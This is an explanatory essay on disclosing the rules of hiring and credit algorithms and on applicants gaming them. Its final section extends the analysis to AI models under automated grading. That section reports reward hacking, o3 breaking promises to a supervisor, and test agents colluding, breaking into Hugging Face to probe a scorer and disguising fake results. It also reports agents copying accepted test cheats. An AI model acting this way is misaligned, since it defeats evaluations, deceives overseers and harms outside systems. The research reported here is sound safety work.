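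Even when a feature meets all four conditions, disclosing it may lead to little extra gaming if people already suspect that it counts. Many of the students in Armstrong and Metaxa's survey had added keywords to their résumés without any announcement that keywords counted. Telling applicants that keywords matter would change their behaviour less than telling them how much each one is worth.

Applicants also can't change what the evaluator has chosen to predict, so disclosing that is safe. Cofone and Strandburg's example is a parole system that predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again. A prisoner gains no advantage from knowing this, but disclosure lets the public ask whether arrests are a fair substitute for violent crime. An employer could similarly reveal that its software looks for people who resemble its current staff.

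Cofone and Strandburg expect complexity to discourage gaming too. If a model combines hundreds of features, a person may have to change many of them together, and she can't learn how from a list of features without weights. This argument is less reassuring now that an applicant can ask an AI model to rewrite her whole résumé at once. She doesn't need to understand the rule if the tool's usual style happens to score well.

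Their argument is also weaker for résumés than for credit scores because a résumé is easier to falsify. A lender gets most of its data from other companies, which a borrower can't easily deceive, while an applicant writes her own résumé. But employers already face this problem when their rules are secret, as the hidden text in résumés shows, so it isn't clear how much worse disclosure would make it.

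Besides keeping the rule secret, an evaluator can defend against gaming by choosing a better proxy. In another of their examples, a charity wants to hire people who are devoted to community service. Almost anyone can meet a requirement of ten hours of volunteering. If the charity instead requires ten hours a week over five years, it can publish the rule, because few people without that devotion would do 2,600 hours of unpaid work to get the job.

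### Disclosing the errors first

An evaluator may have other reasons for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that employers and lenders act partly on the public's behalf, because the law forbids them to discriminate. The public can't easily check their work. An employer that has bought a cheap, inaccurate system has a reason to hide its flaws, and the risk of gaming is a respectable excuse for doing so.

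They therefore want evaluators to begin by disclosing how often the system is wrong and for whom, since nobody can game that information. A false positive gives a good outcome to someone who doesn't deserve it, and a false negative denies one to someone who does. Knowing that a screen rejects a fifth of qualified applicants doesn't help anyone get past it.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. A screen that is wrong 10% of the time could be wrong for 3% of one group and 35% of another, if the second group makes up just over a fifth of applicants. Groups with similar overall error rates can also face different kinds of error. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, had similar overall error rates for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants and wrongly predicted no reoffending more often for white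 defendants.

Under the proposal, uneven errors would create a rebuttable presumption, so the evaluator would have to disclose more unless it could justify the pattern. Sometimes it could. For example, a good food aid system should wrongly grant aid more often than it wrongly denies it, because denying aid to a hungry family is worse than giving it to a family that could manage without it. An employer with many good applicants has a more selfish reason to tolerate errors, because it loses almost nothing by rejecting some of them. If most of the people it wrongly rejects are women, the harm falls mostly on women.

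Further disclosure could come in stages, starting with the data sources and moving on to the features and the model. The most detailed information could go only to an auditor, a regulator or a court, which would keep it from applicants who might exploit it.

Cofone and Strandburg also use error rates to test the gaming argument. People usually can't game a very accurate system, because its features are causally linked to the quality it assesses. When a system is very inaccurate, there is little reason to expect changed applications to create more errors than they correct. The Kenyan income rule fits this, since it was inaccurate to begin with and publishing it raised its error only slightly. Systems of middling accuracy are the hard cases, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that keeping a gameable rule secret is sometimes the best option.

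The proposal is hard to apply to hiring because an employer rarely learns how rejected applicants would have done the job. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more carefully. If there are no reliable error rates, they would compare the share of each group that gets a good outcome and treat a marked gap as a reason for suspicion. But such a gap isn't necessarily an error, since the groups may differ in experience or training.

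Error rates also do little to correct an applicant's beliefs about the rule. A woman who learns that a screen wrongly rejects a third of qualified women has a reason to complain or apply elsewhere, but she still doesn't know whether to work on her résumé or her cover letter.

### The case for withholding detail

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, give a fuller account of the harms of gaming. They use "gaming" without implying that anyone has cheated. In their example, a health programme rewards exercise and good food, and someone games it by buying carrots he doesn't eat and strapping his fitness tracker to his dog.

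Gaming usually makes estimates less accurate, which harms other people too. If lenders can't tell good borrowers from bad ones, they lend less to everyone. People who don't game end up subsidising those who do, who are often richer, better educated, or more willing to bend the truth. Even if the evaluator corrects for all of this, everyone has wasted time and effort.

Bambauer and Zarsky describe secrecy as one of several defences against gaming, and they don't conclude that rules should always be secret. The other defences also harm some people. An evaluator can give more weight to things that people can't easily change, such as their postcode or occupation, which is hard on people from poor neighbourhoods. It can also change its rule often, which favours people with the resources to keep working it out. So a law that forbids secrecy might not have the effect that Cofone and Strandburg hope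 for, because some evaluators would look for better proxies but others would look for features that are harder to change and less fair.

Keeping the rule secret is also unfair, because people with money or contacts can often learn about it anyway. Publishing it would remove that advantage, but some people would still be better able to afford the changes.

The case for withholding detail is strongest in fraud control. If a bank announces that it checks every card payment above $500, thieves will keep their payments below that amount. Honest customers will carry on as before, because a check means only a short phone call for them, and the bank will end up checking only honest customers. Bambauer and Zarsky make the same point about police stops. Innocent drivers have little reason to avoid a checkpoint, so those who do avoid it are mostly the people the police want to find.

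The argument for secrecy in fraud detection doesn't carry over to hiring, because qualified and unqualified applicants both want the job, and the qualified ones may find it easier to meet a published standard. American freedom-of-information law makes a similar distinction by letting agencies withhold law enforcement techniques if revealing them could help people get around the law.

Even fraud control burdens innocent people, who may face repeated checks without learning why. An outside auditor could look for these repeated checks without telling thieves about the $500 limit.

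Trade secrecy is a separate argument, because it concerns competitors who might copy a system that someone else paid to develop. Cofone and Strandburg find it most convincing for accurate commercial systems. The argument is weaker when a government pays a company to build a system, because the price already covers development. Cofone and Strandburg also point out that competitors can usually buy a product and take it apart, which limits how long a trade secret lasts. Competitors can't do that with a hiring model, because each outsider sees only a few of its decisions, so the secret could last indefinitely without a duty to disclose.

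### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Some critics object to the word "gaming". Bambauer and Zarsky suspect that people call exploiting a rule cheating when the poor do it and shrewd when the rich do. Families pay for courses that raise a teenager's score on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and few people regard this as dishonest.

Malte Ziewitz, in *Rethinking Gaming* (2019), studied UK consultants paid to make websites appear higher in search results. They had to keep working out which methods were acceptable, because the line between good and bad optimisation kept moving and the search engine could penalise a site for crossing it. Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund, in *"Gaming the System"* (2019), argue that the line platforms draw between legitimate strategy and manipulation is unclear and largely reflects the platforms' own interests.

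A test based on cause and effect partly answers these critics. Cough drops don't protect anyone from infection, whatever a hospital calls them. But the test only works if people agree on the quality being measured, and in hiring the employer decides what a good employee is. An employer whose software rewards applicants for repeating the job advertisement has weak grounds for complaining when they do.

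Cofone and Strandburg's use of "gaming" also involves a judgement. Suppose a qualified woman removes signs of her gender from her résumé because the software wrongly marks women down. She has changed what the evaluator sees without changing her ability, so she is gaming in Bambauer and Zarsky's neutral sense. Cofone and Strandburg call this error correction and welcome it, because she now gets the result she deserved. The employer might see only that she withheld information. An evaluator that cites gaming as a reason for secrecy should therefore have to say what quality it is trying to measure and what change would mislead it.

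### What the law requires

Existing laws differ in how much they require evaluators to reveal.

| Level of disclosure | Law | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| That an AI judges | EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | Tell people when high-risk AI makes decisions about them or helps to make them |
| Which criteria count | New York City, Local Law 144 | Name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, at least ten business days before using it |
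| Which criteria count | Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act | Explain before the interview how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get consent |
| Reasons for one result | US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit |
| Reasons for one result | EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Give meaningful information, on request, about the logic of an automated decision |
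| Reasons for one result | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Explain, on request, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of them requires an evaluator to publish its exact weights.

The two AI Act duties in the table cover tools for screening job applicants and scoring credit, but the Act's list of high-risk credit tools excludes tools that detect financial fraud. Both duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2027 at the latest. Until the rules apply, applicants may have to rely on the GDPR, which has applied since 2018. Article 50 separately requires that people be told when they are dealing directly with an AI such as a chatbot. That duty has the original August 2026 date and could cover an AI interviewer.

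Telling applicants that an AI will judge them corrects the belief that a person will, but they still have to guess everything else. Goergen and colleagues found that people who expect an AI assessor present themselves as more analytical. The notice may therefore replace one mistaken belief with another.

Naming the criteria can do more. Under New York City's law, enforced since July 2023, an applicant might learn that the tool assesses sales experience, so she would stop worrying about her layout. She wouldn't learn how much experience counts or where the cutoff is. Many applicants won't get a notice, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and the city interprets this narrowly in its rules.

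New York also requires a yearly independent audit of such tools for bias. The employer must publish each group's impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for that group divided by its highest selection rate for any group. If it selects 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. These ratios resemble the outcome figures that Cofone and Strandburg would accept when error rates are missing. But a low ratio doesn't oblige the employer to disclose anything more.

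The Illinois law, which has applied since 2020, requires the explanation before the interview, when it is useful to applicants. Explaining the AI reduced embellishment in *From Opacity to Transparency*, but whether an employer's explanation does the same probably depends on how detailed it is. Telling applicants that the software assesses "facial expressions" would correct a belief that it assesses only logic, while telling them it assesses "communication skills" would give them almost no information.

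American lenders that refuse credit must tell the applicant which factors they really used, and can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the official commentary says that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that she has lived there too briefly, so she has to guess whether her stay was too short or too long. If the lender used a credit score from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to see that score. The Sallie Mae experiment suggests that people may pay more punctually once they know their own score.

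European law now goes furthest in correcting beliefs. In case C-203/22, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which can correct a person's beliefs about which features matter and how far she was from being accepted.

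The Court also held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. National law can't automatically put the trade secret first. Cofone and Strandburg recommend similar disclosure to regulators and courts.

The ruling applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so it may not help an applicant whose résumé a recruiter has also read. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court held that a score can count as such a decision if lenders draw strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader because it covers decisions a person makes based on an AI's output.

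None of these laws requires anyone to disclose exact weights, so the Kenyan result is a weak argument against them. The Court's suggestion carries the most risk of gaming, but a lender can reduce that risk by telling a borrower what would happen if she paid down her debt, as well as what would happen if she opened another account.

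## Do AI systems under evaluation also act on beliefs about their evaluator?

Developers train and test AI models with automated graders, such as programs that run a model's code against a set of tests. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model so that answers the grader scores highly become more likely. The model usually can't see the grader's rule, much as a job applicant can't see the rule used by screening software. It can also game the rule by exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking.

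### What it means for a model to have a belief

When researchers say that a model believes something about its grader, they are inferring this from its written reasoning and its behaviour, and occasionally from measurements of its internal activity. They can do this without settling whether a model has beliefs in the way an applicant does.

Written reasoning is the most convenient evidence, but it is incomplete. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, so they test whether a model acts differently when given a different belief.

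Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

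The copy trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy trained to believe that the grader rewards honesty. The figures were 40% and 24% for a version of o3 from earlier in the same run, so the model's behaviour came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader as training went on.

The design resembles the exercises that changed applicants' beliefs about an algorithm, though training on documents is a much stronger intervention than a short writing task. The documents had to describe the grader and the leadership as wanting conflicting things because, in early trials, models that learned what one authority wanted inferred that others wanted it too. The documents may still have changed more than the intended belief. This matters less when comparing the early and late versions, which received the same documents, but that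 comparison covers only one training run.

Even a model with a clear belief may not act on it sensibly. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared language models' choices in repeated games with the best responses to their own internal beliefs about the opponent. Stating those beliefs in the prompt strongly affected the models' choices but didn't consistently improve their results. The best-response formula assumes that a person always makes the best choice given her belief, which is doubtful for models too.

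### A mistaken belief about a scorer

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The main source on their reasoning is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote.

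Each task asked an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and within hours worked out how to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. According to METR, submitting such a flag would have earned a perfect score.

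The agents thought that obtaining the flag in an unintended way would fail because the scorer would also check the record of their actions and disqualify them. This was a reasonable belief, since their instructions ruled out other methods and they had read the benchmark's published paper. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check.

These agents kept working to meet a standard the evaluator didn't apply, like the applicant who already qualifies but makes a needless effort. The threat of a check stopped them from using the simplest cheat, but it also led them to look for ways to make a false result appear genuine and to find out how the scoring worked.

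About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly in the hope of learning about the scorer. The investigators had AI models classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. About 60% seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

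These figures are approximate because the investigators didn't check the classifications in detail and found the two motives hard to separate. They also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

An agent couldn't learn the rule from its own result, because its run ended when it submitted an answer. So the agents pooled what they knew, much as YouTubers compare their view counts, and some risked failing their own tasks to send back information about the scorer. Several of the agents that took this risk thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen the flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them for it, although no such check existed. One, which still had a large budget left, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

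### Learning what the evaluator accepts

The METR team had to reconstruct the agents' beliefs afterwards. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) instead reports 17 experiments that varied what agents could learn about an evaluator. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade code written to satisfy particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass the faulty test anyway.

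Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid also put agents in teams that worked in rounds and shared a file of each other's code from the previous round, in which each submission was labelled accepted or rejected. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% cheated. The cause seems to have been a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. This disclosed the evaluator's decision rule and showed that the evaluator didn't enforce its ban on cheating.

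Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These files contained the agents' own submissions, so part of the gap could arise because some problems prompt more cheating than others in every round. But the effect remained when Vaid controlled the file's contents. Going from no accepted cheats to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1.

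Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled rejected. This suggests that they weren't copying because they had learned what the evaluator would tolerate, since a rejection should then have deterred them. When the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too.

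The agents may simply have been imitating a teammate, or using a method they hadn't previously thought of. Several of Vaid's comparisons help separate these explanations.

| Comparison | Agents who cheated | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| No cheat to copy: without and with the sentence about acceptance | 4 of 68, 30 of 68 | Learning the rule |
| No cheat to copy: empty file, or six honest teammates whose code failed | 0%, 14% | Learning the rule |
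| Agents working alone: without and with an anonymous example of a cheat | 4 of 60, 12 of 60 | Learning a method |
| Accepted cheat in the file: with and without the labels | 81 of 84, 74 of 84 | Mostly method or imitation |
| Accepted cheat: shown as the agent's own earlier attempt, or as a teammate's | 72 of 84, 84 of 84 | Imitation |

Imitation can't explain the first two rows, because the agents had no cheat to copy. Learning the rule can't explain the last row, because an accepted cheat gives the same information about the evaluator whoever wrote it. All three explanations therefore seem to play a part. The agents could also run the visible tests themselves and see that a cheat passed, even if the file said it had been rejected. Since honest code was certain to fail, they had little to lose by cheating.

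Some agents applied what they had learned to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those whose first file had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% versus 32%).

### When the developer allows exploiting the grader

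The models in these experiments didn't change, so an agent lost whatever it learned when its conversation ended. During training, the developer uses the grader's verdicts to change the model being judged. In the hiring examples, an employer instead retrained its own software on what applicants did.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that when models learned to exploit graders on coding tasks, they also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research. The researchers then told the models during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The models still exploited the grader, but they mostly did not misbehave elsewhere.

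The grader gave the same rewards with or without the instruction, so the difference must come from what the model learned by earning them. One explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating against its developer's wishes learns to disregard those wishes generally, while a model given permission to cheat learns only that specific behaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, a model with downloadable weights. The researchers then tried to give the model the same belief before training, using about 56,000 invented documents that described exploiting graders as a useful way to find flaws. The model stated this belief and defended it when challenged. Yet after learning to exploit the tests, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents. Across training runs, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on their measure, while the other model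 scored 0.25 to 0.36.

Højmark and colleagues' documents did change how o3 behaved, but they supplied new claims about what the grader rewards, whereas Jose and Stastny were trying to override a link between cheating and bad behaviour that their model had probably absorbed from its original training text. When Jose and Stastny used documents to create a new link, between exploiting graders and a particular style of moral reasoning, the model did generalise as the documents described.

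Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train some of its Claude models, but other researchers have found limits. According to Jose and Stastny, a replication by Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke, who attribute part of the effect to having any fixed prompt during training. Whatever the prompt says, a model may tie a behaviour to it and drop that behaviour once the prompt is gone. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, two small models exploited a loophole almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it.

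The wording of the instruction does seem to matter, though. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that four training instructions unrelated to reward hacking worked much worse than instructions that encouraged it.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Models are easier to experiment on than people. Researchers can change what a model believes with one sentence in its instructions, and can repeat a test on copies that don't remember earlier runs. Job applicants have heard rumours about hiring software for years, and can face an unfamiliar interview only once.

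However, copies of one model don't give independent opinions. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack came from a single OpenAI research model, so their agreement about the scorer was weak evidence that they were right. Their mistakes wouldn't average out, any more than those of a thousand applicants who had read the same bad advice.

The best-response formula also requires knowing what a model gains by passing and loses by cheating, and both are hard to determine. A job applicant wants the job and has one free weekend, but an agent in Vaid's experiments received no obvious benefit from an accepted submission, and writing a few lines of dishonest code took very little effort. Højmark and colleagues' method doesn't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it for another reason, such as to avoid being modified. Some of the agents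 that METR studied also gave up their own chances in order to help other agents, which a formula based on self-interest wouldn't predict unless they already expected to fail.

Models can respond very differently to the same information about an evaluator. In 84 of Vaid's trials, Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. It evidently understood that the test was wrong, so it probably gave more weight to its instructions than to passing. That may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.
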